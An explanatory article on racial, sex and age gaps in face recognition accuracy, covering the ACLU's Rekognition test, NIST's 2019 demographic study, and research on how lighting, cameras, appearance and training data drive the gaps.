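Amazon argued that the mix of people in the gallery might have skewed the results. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services, wrote in a blog post quoted by Gizmodo that the mugshots were "not appropriately representative". The objection has merit because most false matches involve people of the same race. Even an algorithm with equal false match rates for every group would therefore produce more false positives for whichever group had more photographs in the gallery.

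If false matches occurred only between two people of colour or between two white people, and at the same rate in both groups, people of colour would need to make up a little over 70% of the gallery to produce the ratio of 2.6. Snow's account doesn't give the gallery's racial make-up, so the test can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the gallery. The Federation of American Scientists treats the result as some indication that Rekognition made more false positives for people of colour, and a stronger conclusion would be hard to justify.

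Gizmodo answered that police galleries have the same skew, because police arrest darker-skinned people disproportionately. If so, this skew would contribute to the harm caused by a real search, whoever is to blame for it. The ACLU's test is better evidence about mugshot searches than about Rekognition's accuracy on different races.

Amazon objected mainly to the confidence threshold. In its first statement, which Inverse printed in full in *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, the company said that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that it advised police to use at least 95%. The next day, 27 July, Wood (2018) raised the figure for police to 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*.

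The company's first statement also described the threshold as the "percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match". If that were true, at least 22 of the ACLU's 28 matches should have been correct, but all 28 were wrong.

According to GeekWire, Wood reported that Amazon had repeated the test with a threshold of 99% and a gallery of 850,000 faces, and had found no false matches. This is good evidence that the threshold mattered, because at the false match rate in the ACLU's test, a gallery of that size would have produced a false positive in more than four out of five searches. But Amazon had also changed the gallery, and a result with no errors in any group cannot show whether the algorithm is equally accurate across groups. A count of false matches also doesn't measure how often a search at 99% would miss people who are in the gallery.

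The ACLU did not dispute that a higher threshold would reduce false matches, but it objected that Amazon had left users to discover this for themselves. It pointed out that Rekognition set the same 80% default for everyone without asking what they were using it for, and that Amazon's website showed 80% in an example of verifying users by their faces. A 2017 guide to searching arrest photographs, which Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used 85%. The ACLU (2018) also noted that the recommended figure had gone from 80% to 99% within 48 hours.

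Later reporting about the same sheriff's office supported the ACLU on this point. According to *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Gizmodo found that the office used no minimum threshold. Its system, which Amazon had helped to design, returned the five most similar faces however low their scores. Wood defended the practice, saying that people reviewed every lead, but Amazon later went back to recommending a 99% threshold for police.

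## NIST's 2019 study of 189 algorithms

The 2018 audits covered four companies' products, and only the ACLU's audit tested recognition. In December 2019, NIST published a far larger test, in which Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. They measured false matches and false non-matches separately by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Later claims of progress use their results as the baseline.

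### Who submits algorithms

The study was part of NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, an ongoing programme that NIST now calls the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Companies and a few universities submit software, and NIST runs it unaltered on government photographs. Researchers had known since 2003 that accuracy varied with age and sex. From 2017, NIST reported gaps in verification accuracy about once a month. The 2019 study used larger collections of photographs and was the first to measure gaps in identification accuracy.

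The study covers only developers that chose to submit algorithms. NIST counted 99 of them and called this a majority of the industry, although the report's list has 106 names. The list includes Microsoft, NEC, Toshiba, Tencent and Megvii, the company behind Face++, but not Amazon, IBM, Apple or Google. The study therefore can't be used to check the ACLU's test of Amazon's Rekognition.

NIST tested prototypes submitted by developers, which were not necessarily on sale. According to Grother and colleagues, developers in the programme mainly tried to reduce false non-matches for everyone. A developer could therefore do well while leaving a large gap between groups in false matches.

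### The photographs

All the photographs came from databases of the FBI, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

| Collection | People shown | Group labels | Main use in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | People arrested in the US | Race, sex, age | Both kinds of error, and all searches |
| Immigration applications | Applicants from around the world | Country of birth, sex, age | False matches by country |
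| Visas | Visa applicants, including young children | Country of birth, sex, age | False matches by age |
| Border crossings | Travellers entering the US | Country of birth, sex, age | False non-matches in poorer photographs |

The first three collections mostly meet official standards for portraits. In the late 1990s, the FBI asked NIST to draw up good practice for mugshots, and this work explicitly considered how to photograph both dark and light skin. Border officers take photographs under time pressure, and the images are often badly lit, off-centre or blurred by compression.

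NIST used no surveillance footage or pictures from the internet, so the study can't show how large the gaps would be for a still from a shop's security camera. But poor photography is unlikely to explain gaps in false matches that appear in well-lit portraits.

### How NIST set the thresholds

NIST set a separate threshold for each algorithm and applied it to every group. For the international comparisons, it chose the threshold at which the algorithm falsely matched 3 in 100,000 pairs of mugshots. Some chart captions say these pairs showed white men, while another says NIST paired people at random. The first description fits the results better, because many algorithms came close to that false match rate for Eastern European men.

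In the test on US mugshots, NIST set the threshold to give white men a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, then compared other groups' rates with that baseline.

A threshold set on one kind of photograph did not always suit another. Algorithms from SenseTime, Panasonic and a research institute in Shenzhen had high false match rates on application photographs for nearly every pair of countries. Grother and colleagues suspect that the threshold, which was set on mugshots, was wrong for these photographs. Anyone who installs such software with a threshold from another source could have the same problem.

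### False matches by country, sex and age

In its largest test, NIST compared each of about 442,000 application photographs with a similar number of photographs of other people. This gave 195 billion comparisons for each of 126 verification algorithms. The people photographed came from 24 countries, which NIST grouped into seven regions.

False match rates were usually lowest for Eastern Europeans and highest for East Africans, West Africans and East Asians. Rates for South Asians and Central Americans were also raised, but somewhat less. The rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold increase to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

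The table gives results for two algorithms that Grother and colleagues rate among the more accurate, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu. Each figure is for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, and the target was 3.

| False matches per 100,000 comparisons | Imperial, men 36–50 | Imperial, women 36–50 | Imperial, women over 65 | Yitu, men 36–50 |
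|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 7.6 | 95 | 3.2 |
| India | 26 | 76 | 1,100 | 4.5 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 120 | 1,400 | 11 |
| Mexico | 71 | 110 | 600 | 37 |
| China | 100 | 280 | 3,400 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 150 | 540 | 4,200 | 11 |
| Somalia | 680 | 4,900 | 17,000 | 250 |

With Imperial's algorithm, two middle-aged Chinese men were about 30 times as likely to match falsely as two Polish men, and two Somali men about 200 times as likely. Somali faces had the highest false match rate with almost every algorithm. Grother and colleagues rejected faulty records and a small sample as explanations, because the test included nearly 2,000 Somali men and the high rates also appeared when the algorithms compared Somalis with Ethiopians. Most of the Somali women wore a headdress that covered their hair and ears, which may have made their faces harder for the software to tell apart. The men almost never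 wore one, so headdresses can't fully explain the high rates.

Most algorithms made more false matches for women than for men, typically by a factor of 2 to 5. The difference was smaller in the mugshots.

Age received less public attention than race, but its effect could be just as large. With Imperial's algorithm, women over 65 had roughly ten times the false match rate of women aged 36 to 50 from the same country. In the visa photographs, the algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 40 same-sex pairs of children aged four or under from the same region. The rate was about 1 in 1,000 for adults in their twenties and thirties, and 1 in 100 for people over 72.

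### American Indians

In the US mugshots, American Indians, a category that also includes Alaska Natives, had the highest false match rates. With Imperial's algorithm, the rate was 68 times as high for American Indian women as for white men, and 47 times as high for American Indian men. For Black and Asian women, it was about ten times as high.

Grother and colleagues could not explain the American Indian result. They think duplicate records are an unlikely cause, because fingerprints support the identities in the mugshot collection. The international collections cannot be used to check the result, because NIST left out people born in the US.

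### Algorithms developed in East Asia

Several Chinese algorithms, including those from Yitu, Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua, did not have raised false match rates for East Asian faces. This is evidence that other algorithms' high rates were not an unavoidable result of how East Asian faces look.

NIST said in its announcement that algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference in false positives between Asian and Caucasian faces. The full report shows that this was true of only some of them. Algorithms from the Chinese companies SenseTime and Deepglint had the usual high false positive rates for East Asian faces, and algorithms from developers in India and Bangladesh did no better than others on South Asian faces.

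The pattern suggests that training data matters, although NIST did not test causes. Yitu said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals.

Yitu's false match rate was at the target for Chinese men, but about six times the target for Ghanaian men, ten times for Filipino men and more than 80 times for Somali men. Grother and colleagues describe its rates within both East Asia and West Africa as close to the target, which is generous given the Filipino and Ghanaian results. In the mugshots, the rate for American Indians was about 25 times the rate for white men.

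### False non-matches

Gaps in false non-match rates were much smaller, usually less than a factor of 3, and which groups had the highest and lowest rates depended on the photographs. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates, while Asian people and American Indians had the highest. In the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. In these images, Grother and colleagues found dark-skinned faces underexposed against bright backgrounds, which was not a problem in the mugshots.

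Women usually had higher rates than men, but there were many exceptions. In the border photographs, for example, men from Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica had higher rates than women from the same countries.

False non-match rates depended more on the algorithm than on the group. On the border photographs, they ranged from about 0.1% to over 10% between algorithms. For the more accurate algorithms, the rates differed between countries by only a factor of two or three. The best algorithm's rate was below 1% for nearly every group, with a maximum of about 1.4% for young Liberian and Somali women.

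These results cover both kinds of error for Imperial's algorithm on the mugshots at the same strict threshold, which is more informative than looking at either kind alone.

| Group | False non-match rate | False matches per million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian women | 1.70% | 500 |
| American Indian men | 1.21% | 250 |
| Asian women | 1.43% | 40 |
| Asian men | 0.51% | 16 |
| Black women | 0.36% | 25 |
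| Black men | 0.21% | 10 or fewer |
| White women | 0.77% | 10 or fewer |
| White men | 0.62% | 10 or fewer |

Black women had more false matches than white women but fewer false non-matches. A higher threshold for Black women could therefore reduce the gap in false matches without necessarily giving them more false non-matches than white women. American Indian women had more of both errors than white women, so a higher threshold for them would widen the gap in false non-matches.

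The false non-match rates in this table differ by a factor of up to 8, more than the usual 3. This may be due to ageing rather than race. Ageing is a major cause of false non-matches, and Grother and colleagues note that more time may have passed between the photographs of people in some groups.

### Searches

NIST tested identification only on mugshots. Its *Identification error characteristics by race and sex* (2019) describes three experiments, each designed to isolate one factor. The first used a gallery of 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men aged 21 to 40. The second compared white women with white men, and the third Black women with Black men. NIST searched for about 100,000 people from each group who were in the gallery and 100,000 who were not. It did not intend the experiments to imitate any real use.

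With many algorithms, the false positive identification rate was about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men at the same threshold. Black men usually had slightly lower false negative rates than white men, and women usually had higher rates than men.

Grother and colleagues found no detectable gap in false positives for some algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. A search algorithm can more easily avoid such a gap than a verification algorithm, because it can use the other faces in the gallery to adjust its scores.

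The sample was large enough to make this result convincing for Black and white adults. If 0.3% of searches for absent people produced a false positive, each group would have about 300, and a twofold gap would be obvious. The evidence for other groups is much weaker. The three experiments included no Asian people, American Indians, children or older adults. NIST compared the scores that Asian, Black and white people received in another set of searches, but only 1,244 of those searches were for absent Asian women. NIST also warns in *Candidate list score magnitudes by sex and race* (2019) that these are median scores, which do not show how often false positives occur.

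Removing the gap in false positives may also have increased false negatives for Black men. With most algorithms, Black men had fewer false negatives than white men, but Grother and colleagues list seven developers whose algorithms were exceptions. Three of them (Idemia, Aware and Tevian) are among the six with no detectable gap in false positives. One possible explanation is that these algorithms gave Black men lower scores generally, which would prevent false positives but also make correct matches harder to find.

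### Opposite headlines

Civil liberties groups stressed that most of the algorithms had demographic gaps, while the think tank ITIF stressed that the gaps were undetectable in the best ones. The Security Industry Association (2020) argued that the technology worked "far more effectively" across groups than the press had reported, and complained that people had drawn misleading conclusions from a very technical document. All three could find support in the report, which has 17 annexes and more than 1,200 pages of charts, usually with one chart per algorithm. Grother and colleagues gave no averages across algorithms, because a system normally uses only one.

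Civil liberties groups were right that most of the algorithms differed in accuracy between demographic groups. NIST said the same in its announcement, and the charts for false matches support it. NIST also said that false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for Caucasian faces. In the main report, however, the hundredfold gaps mostly involve people born in Africa, especially East Africans and West African women, compared with Eastern Europeans. For US mugshots, the report describes roughly tenfold increases for Black and Asian women. The claim that African Americans are 100 times as likely to be misidentified is therefore a poor summary of the study.

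ITIF's point holds for searches involving Black and white adults, but not for verification. Even Yitu's algorithm, which Grother and colleagues singled out for its more even results, had large gaps for Somalis and American Indians. NIST added that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. This was true of NEC's, which was the most accurate on many measures, but not of Aware's, which missed roughly 1% to 7% of the people in the gallery even without a threshold, compared with less than 1% for Imperial's.

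The trade association said nearly all false match rates were below 1%, relying partly on US mugshot results that were not broken down by age. In the international test, Imperial's algorithm had a false match rate above 1% for women over 65 from 14 of the 24 countries, although its overall target was 0.003%.

Grother and colleagues offered the reassurance that false non-match rates were at least ten times lower than the 35% error rate Gender Shades found for darker-skinned women. But the 35% figure measures errors in gender classification, not recognition, and they had criticised others for confusing the two. The comparison also uses false non-match rates, which differed less between demographic groups than false match rates did.

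The study does not show how many people the gaps affected. A gap found in most of the algorithms would not necessarily affect most searches or passport checks, and the report does not identify which of the 189 algorithms police forces, airports or companies were using.

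## How light, cameras and appearance affect accuracy

Grother and colleagues measured the gaps between groups in 2019 but did not test what caused them. The gaps come partly from how developers train their networks, which the next section covers, and partly from lighting, camera position, and people's hair, make-up and glasses. Poor photographs explain much of the gap in false non-matches but little of the gap in false matches.

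### Exposure and camera angle

Most digital photographs store brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If a camera sets its exposure for a bright background, it may record a dark-skinned face using only the lowest part of that scale. The shading that shows the shape of a cheek or an eyelid then covers only a few brightness levels or disappears. Too much light causes the same loss of detail in fair skin at the top of the scale, where whole patches turn white. Brightening or darkening the image later can't restore detail that the camera did not record.

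A poor photograph gives the network less information, so it may give two photographs of the same person a low score. NIST says that under-exposure of dark skin and over-exposure of fair skin can raise one group's false non-match rate in this way. Its other example is a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people, which photographs a tall traveller's face from below. Software can rotate the image to level the eyes, but this doesn't correct for a face tilted up or down relative to the camera. Men are taller than women on average, so a badly placed camera can create a gap in error rates between the sexes even if the algorithm is equally accurate for both.

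Exposure varies a good deal even in mugshots. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 photographs from MORPH, a research collection of mugshot-style images with controlled indoor lighting. The average was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. ArcFace, an open-source recognition algorithm, told people apart best when brightness was between about 160 and 205. About 60% of the photographs of white people fell in that range, compared with only about a quarter of those of Black people. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person, as operators of iris scanners already do.

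Bright lighting can put white people at a disadvantage. White women in MORPH had lower same-person scores than Black women, and in at least 2,197 of their 10,941 photographs, a quarter or more of the facial skin was nearly pure white. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, tested how much of this gap was due to lighting. When they picked 1,000 pairs of photographs from each group in which the two images were almost equally bright, the gap shrank by 47%. When they instead picked pairs with more varied shading across the face, it shrank by up to 58%, mainly because white women's scores rose. Lighting may not explain the whole reduction, since photographs with matching light may also have been taken closer together in time. The researchers measured scores, not error rates.

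### Tests with volunteers and real cameras

Old photographs seldom come with a record of the camera or a measurement of the person's skin. The Department of Homeland Security's test programme in Maryland avoids this problem by recruiting volunteers. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which 363 people used 11 commercial camera systems and a single leading algorithm compared all the images. People with darker skin took longer to complete the process and had lower similarity scores when images of the same person were compared. Skin reflectance, measured from each volunteer's enrolment photograph, predicted both effects better than self-reported race.

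The effect of reflectance also depended on the camera system, and was almost negligible for the most accurate system. Since the algorithm was the same throughout, this is good evidence that some systems took worse pictures of people with dark skin.

Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. For each one, a statistical procedure selected the factors that best explained same-person scores. It selected skin lightness for 61% of the combinations and race for only 6%, always together with lightness. Taller people also had lower scores on some systems, probably because of the camera's height. In a later round of tests, glasses affected 96% of the models and darker skin 57%, according to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain*.

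In *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, Vemury and Sirotin (2022) report that the link between skin tone and scores held among Black volunteers but not among white ones. They attribute some of the link to poor images, which may result from how manufacturers calibrate cameras. To calibrate a camera, a manufacturer photographs a chart of standard colours and corrects the camera until it reproduces them. Vemury and Sirotin measured the lightness of volunteers' facial skin with a colormeter, and it ranged from 23 to 66 on a scale where 0 is black and 100 is white. The skin-coloured patches on one classic chart cover only 36 to 65, so a manufacturer could calibrate a camera perfectly on that chart without checking it on the darkest skin.

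### Faces that software fails to find

A system has to find a face before it can compare it, and it can fail at either step. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers use two kiosks that were about to be widely used for processing travellers. One kiosk failed to get a usable image of 2 people, and the other failed for 44 (7%).

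The second kiosk used an older face detector from OpenCV, a free software library. To find out whether the detector was at fault, the researchers ran it on the first kiosk's photographs, and it missed 8.4% of the faces. After accounting for glasses and head coverings, they estimated that it would miss 0.28% of people with the lightest skin in the sample and 24% of those with the darkest. The 24% estimate is rough, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. A newer neural-network detector found every face in the same photographs.

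The old detector had trouble with dark skin only in poorer images. It missed only 0.32% of faces in enrolment portraits of the same volunteers, taken against a grey background, so testing on portraits alone would not have revealed the problem. Another free detector, from the library Dlib, was also nearly faultless on the portraits, but on the kiosk photographs its estimated failure rate rose from close to zero for the shortest volunteers to 23% for the tallest, although that estimate is even less certain.

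A prototype tested for PreCheck, a US airport security programme, was also less successful at capturing faces with darker skin, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. It captured a face between 88% and 97% of the time. Officials responded by adding a manual option. Systems already in full operation worked more than 99% of the time on average.

### Brightness, skin tone and false matches

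Poor exposure can also make different people look alike. Wu and colleagues give the example of two people whose well-exposed photographs had a similarity score of 0.005. When both photographs were under-exposed, the score was 0.339, because little detail remained to distinguish them.

To see how this affects the gaps between groups, Wu and colleagues set ArcFace's threshold so that white men had one false match in 10,000 comparisons, then sorted the pairs by brightness. The "all pairs" column below combines their figures for the brightness ranges. A dash means there were too few pairs for a reliable rate.

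| False matches per 100,000 comparisons | All pairs | Both of middling brightness | Both very dark | Both very bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 10 | 10 | – | 26 |
| White women | 41 | 36 | – | 101 |
| Black men | 36 | 37 | 46 | – |
| Black women | 327 | 327 | 519 | – |

Exposure affects the false match rate within a group. Very bright photographs nearly tripled the rate for white men and women, and very dark ones raised it by 59% for Black women. But Black women's rate was about 33 times white men's among all pairs and 34 times among pairs of medium brightness, so removing the badly exposed photographs didn't narrow the gap. Pairs of very dark photographs raise a group's overall rate, but pairs with one dark and one bright photograph lower it, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The medium range covers 70% of all the photographs, so Black women's images within it may still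 have been darker than white men's. But very dark photographs raised Black women's rate by only 59%, so small differences in exposure can't account for a 34-fold gap.

Wu and colleagues also ran a commercial algorithm on the same photographs and got very different results. At medium brightness, it falsely matched Black men about a third as often as white men, and its highest false match rate was for white women. Since the photographs were the same, the difference must come from the algorithms.

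Darker skin is often given as the reason for the higher false match rate among Black people. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by research groups at Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, describes two experiments in which Krishnapriya and colleagues tested this explanation. They looked only at Black men in the MORPH dataset, so that race and sex stayed constant while skin tone varied. They then compared two samples of pairs of different men. Pairs in the first sample had similarity scores just above a typical threshold, so a system would falsely match them, while pairs in the second had average scores. If dark skin caused false matches, the first sample should have contained more dark-skinned men.

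In the first experiment, three people rated the skin tone in each photograph on a six-point scale, and the ratings in the two samples were nearly the same for both algorithms the researchers tried. In the second, the researchers used the grey background to correct the colours, and had six people and a computer program rate the photographs. The correction changed individual ratings considerably. Before it, most of one man's 150 photographs had been rated as light-skinned because of glare on his forehead, nose and cheeks. Even with the corrected colours, the two samples had similar skin tones.

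These experiments are fairly good evidence against a strong effect of skin tone among Black men, though ratings from photographs are imprecise, which could hide a weak effect. They are weaker evidence about the gap between Black and white people, because almost none of the men had ratings in the two lightest categories. NIST's results by country are stronger evidence. Imperial College London's algorithm falsely matched middle-aged Chinese men about twice as often as Nigerian men, which darker skin can't explain.

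### Hair, make-up and the gap between women and men

Women tend to have more of both kinds of error than men. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suspected that this was because women's photographs show less of the face. They used software to label each part of an image as face or something else, such as hair, neck or clothing. In MORPH, the face typically filled 25% to 45% of the image for women and 45% to 70% for men. Women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces, and their chins did not extend as far down the image.

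The researchers then equalised the visible face area. They masked the parts of every image that were rarely visible in women's photographs, then paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. This left 4,730 photographs of white women and 12,383 of Black women, with the same numbers of white and Black men. ArcFace's false non-match rate for women was then the same as for men, or slightly lower. In a third collection, of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close.

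Make-up may explain some of the remaining difference. It was more common in the celebrity photographs than in the mugshots, and balancing it between the sexes lowered women's false non-match rates further. Albiero and colleagues cite an earlier study in which light make-up helped recognition, perhaps by making faces more distinctive, while heavy make-up hindered it.

Changes in appearance over time may also contribute. In Sirotin and Vemury's tests, sex helped to explain same-person scores for 46% of the systems when the reference photographs came from earlier days. With photographs from the same day, the share fell by more than half. A woman who changes her hair or make-up would be harder to match to an old photograph. But the same-day photographs were also of high quality, so the passage of time may not be the only reason for the difference.

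Albiero and colleagues' experiment identifies a cause of the gap but not a remedy, because it worked partly by removing information from the men's images. Asking people to tuck their hair behind their ears is possible for passport photos but not for security cameras. A woman whom a system fails to recognise is affected in much the same way whether the cause is her hair or the algorithm.

Equalising the visible area did not remove the gap in false matches between women and men. The 2023 review describes tests of whether face size and shape could explain the gap, using three-dimensional scans of 583 women and 480 men. Men's faces were longer on average and varied more in length, which might make them easier to tell apart. But when the researchers selected men and women with a similar spread of face lengths, images of two different women still received higher similarity scores than images of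 two different men. Matching the sexes on face width, or on the ratio of width to length, made no visible difference either.

Albiero and colleagues propose that two women's faces are inherently more alike than two men's, based on an experiment that grouped similar faces. This may be true, but "inherently" is a strong word, since any measure of similarity depends on the method used. They found a gap in false matches between the sexes in the mugshots even with an algorithm trained on equal numbers of men and women, so a shortage of women in the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

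### Whether poor images widen the gaps

NIST's critics object that its photographs are much better than those police often use in searches. The Federation of American Scientists argues that accuracy gaps may be larger in uncontrolled settings than benchmarks suggest, and are harder to measure there. NIST reports that false match gaps appear even in images of "pristine quality". Both claims can be true, because poor images could widen gaps that already exist in good ones.

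There is good evidence that poor images widen the gaps in false non-match rates. The older OpenCV detector missed almost nobody in enrolment portraits but many dark-skinned people in kiosk photographs. NIST's 2019 results also fit this pattern. Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in mugshots, but travellers born in Africa and the Caribbean had raised rates in border photographs. The current NIST tests partly allow for the effect of poor images, because they measure false non-matches by comparing medium-quality border photographs with good portraits. However, NIST's verification test measures false matches only on good portraits.

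The accuracy gap between skin tones also varies between whole systems. In the Department of Homeland Security's 2021 tests, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* reports that the median system identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of those with darker skin, and that the worst system had a gap of 10 percentage points. The systems used different algorithms as well as different cameras, so image quality may not explain the whole difference.

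The effect of poor images on false matches is less clear. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on whether both photographs have the same fault. Two dark images of different people look more alike, but a dark image and a bright one look less alike. A blurred still from a security camera is usually compared with sharp gallery photographs, so at a fixed threshold it might produce fewer false matches than a good portrait would. That would help little in a police search without a threshold, which returns candidates however low their scores. The blur would also lower the score of the right person, if that person is in the gallery, and so make it easier for someone else to rank first.

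NIST's newer identification test searches good portraits against a gallery of medium-quality border photographs. NIST highlights one algorithm whose false positive identification rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, which explains a small part of the gap. Without the same searches on a gallery of good portraits, we can't tell whether the border photographs widened the gap.

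Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) also degraded good photographs on purpose in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*. They blurred the probes, shrank them from 224 pixels across to 28, or distorted them as if by hot air, and they used some probes of people in sunglasses. They wanted to predict whether the top candidate in a search was really the person in the probe. If the candidate is the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top. A wrong candidate may have matched because of something incidental, such as a beard, an expression or the lighting, which their other photographs may not share.

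Bhatta and colleagues trained a small network to use the ranks of three other photographs to predict whether a candidate is false. Its accuracy differed only slightly between groups, though it was a little lower for women in some conditions. Such a check could therefore help catch false candidates from poor footage without favouring one group much over another. The experiment did not test whether poor footage produces more false candidates for some groups than for others.

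## How training data and model design affect accuracy

Wu and colleagues found that different algorithms can produce very different accuracy gaps between groups on the same photographs, so the way developers design and train a network must matter. Groups with few people in the training data tend to get more false matches, but including the same number of people from each group does not make the error rates equal.

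### How a network learns to separate people

Researchers mostly train networks on photographs of public figures. One well-known collection, MS-Celeb-1M, has ten million images of about 100,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. During training, a formula called the loss measures how badly the network has placed each photograph, and the computer adjusts the network to make the loss smaller. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* sets out the formula that ArcFace uses. Each person in the training data has a centre, a direction that the embeddings of their photographs should point in. For a photograph of person y,

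loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_c) ) ]

Here θ_y is the angle between the embedding and the person's own centre, each θ_c is the angle to another person's centre, and the sum runs over all the other people. The scale s is usually 64, and the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The loss is small only if the embedding is closer to the person's own centre than to any other by more than the margin.

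This formula rewards the network only for separating the people in the training data. The network will work on people outside the training data only if the features it has learned also distinguish them. The Federation gives an extreme example, in which the training data includes only one Black person. The network could recognise that person by dark skin alone, so training would not require it to learn what distinguishes one Black person from another.

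A less extreme shortage has a similar effect, and the shortage is more severe when counted in pairs of people than in individuals. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a training set, or 1%, belong to group B. The set contains about 50 million pairs of different people, but only 4,950, or 0.01%, consist of two members of group B.

The loss gives extra weight to the nearest wrong centres. At a scale of 64, a centre whose cosine is 0.1 higher counts about 600 times as much, so the network still has to separate the members of group B from one another. But with only 100 people, it may be able to do this using quirks of their photographs, such as a hairstyle or a typical pose, which don't help it recognise people it wasn't trained on. Separating the other 9,900 people this way is much harder, so the network has to learn features that work for most of their faces.

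When the system later compares two strangers from group B, their embeddings are too close together, so their similarity score is too high. This raises group B's score distribution, as in the example in the first section, where a small shift led to many more false matches.

### Evidence from Western and East Asian algorithms

In 2011, Phillips and colleagues found that Western algorithms were more accurate on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces. The Federation of American Scientists, which summarises the result, thinks training data is the likely reason. If East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, or photographed less well, both sets of algorithms should have done worse on them. The study predates current neural networks, but NIST's 2019 results for some Chinese algorithms, covered earlier, are consistent with its findings. US-developed algorithms, by contrast,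 had similarly high false positive rates for Asian, African American and American Indian faces, according to the news release reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019).

In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, researchers at the Maryland laboratory tested five commercial algorithms on images of 333 volunteers. All five gave higher similarity scores to two different people of the same race and sex than to two people who differed in both. An iris-recognition algorithm did not. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which separates a table of scores into distinct patterns, and checked whether people of the same race and sex clustered together in each one. This clustering accounted for only 10% of the variation in scores on average, and between 6% and 14% for individual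 algorithms.

A small share of the variation in scores can still produce most of the errors, because false matches come from the highest scores. Vemury, Howard and Sirotin (2022), in *Feature Vector Clustering*, report that 80% of face recognition false positives were between people of the same race and sex, and that NIST found higher scores within groups in all 138 algorithms it examined. The effect also predates current networks. *Demographic effects on estimates of automatic face recognition performance* describes an algorithm that combined three of the best entries in a US government competition. The threshold needed to keep its false alarm rate at 1 in 1,000 changed when the pairs of faces were of the same race or sex.

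The software tends to score two people from the same group as more alike than two people from different groups. This is true of white men as well as other groups, so it does not by itself put any group at a disadvantage. Accuracy differs when the embeddings, the numerical representations of faces that the software compares, are more tightly bunched for some groups than for others. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, measured how far embeddings were from the average for their group. Caucasian faces were the most spread out, which is consistent with the software's generally higher accuracy on them.

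### Equal numbers of men and women

If crowding comes from a shortage of data, training on equal numbers of people from each group should remove it. To test this for sex, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 networks using two collections of photographs, three loss formulas and seven mixes of men and women (*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, 2020). Each network was trained on photographs of 22,499 people. The table gives results for the most accurate combination of training collection and loss formula, tested on white people in MORPH, the collection of mugshot-style images, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

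| Training data | False non-match rate, men | False non-match rate, women |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 9.09% | 2.29% |
| 75% women | 1.41% | 2.43% |
| Half and half | 0.76% | 2.55% |
| 75% men | 0.79% | 3.49% |
| All men | 0.50% | 5.06% |

When the training set had equal numbers of women and men, women had more than three times as many false non-matches as men. The gap in percentage points was smallest when 75% of the people in the training set were women. (The paper's abstract says that a mostly male set minimises the gap, but its tables show the reverse.) Compared with the equal set, the 75% female set reduced women's false non-match rate by only 0.12 percentage points and raised men's by 0.65, so the gap narrowed mostly because the system got worse for men.

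Even with a separate network for each sex, trained only on photographs of that sex, the error rate was 2.29% for women and 0.50% for men. A shortage of women in the training data can't explain that difference. Hair and make-up, discussed in the previous section, are more likely explanations.

Balancing the numbers of men and women can also reduce accuracy, because it leaves less training data. The full collection had 59,563 men and 22,499 women. When Albiero and colleagues discarded enough men to equalise the numbers, the false non-match rate rose from 0.61% to 0.91% for white women and from 0.19% to 0.35% for white men. Errors also rose slightly for Black women and men. Balancing helped most with the simplest of the three loss formulas, which was weaker to begin with. With that formula, discarding men improved accuracy for both sexes in every test, and on one test collection it roughly halved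 the false non-match rate for Black women, from 30% to 15%.

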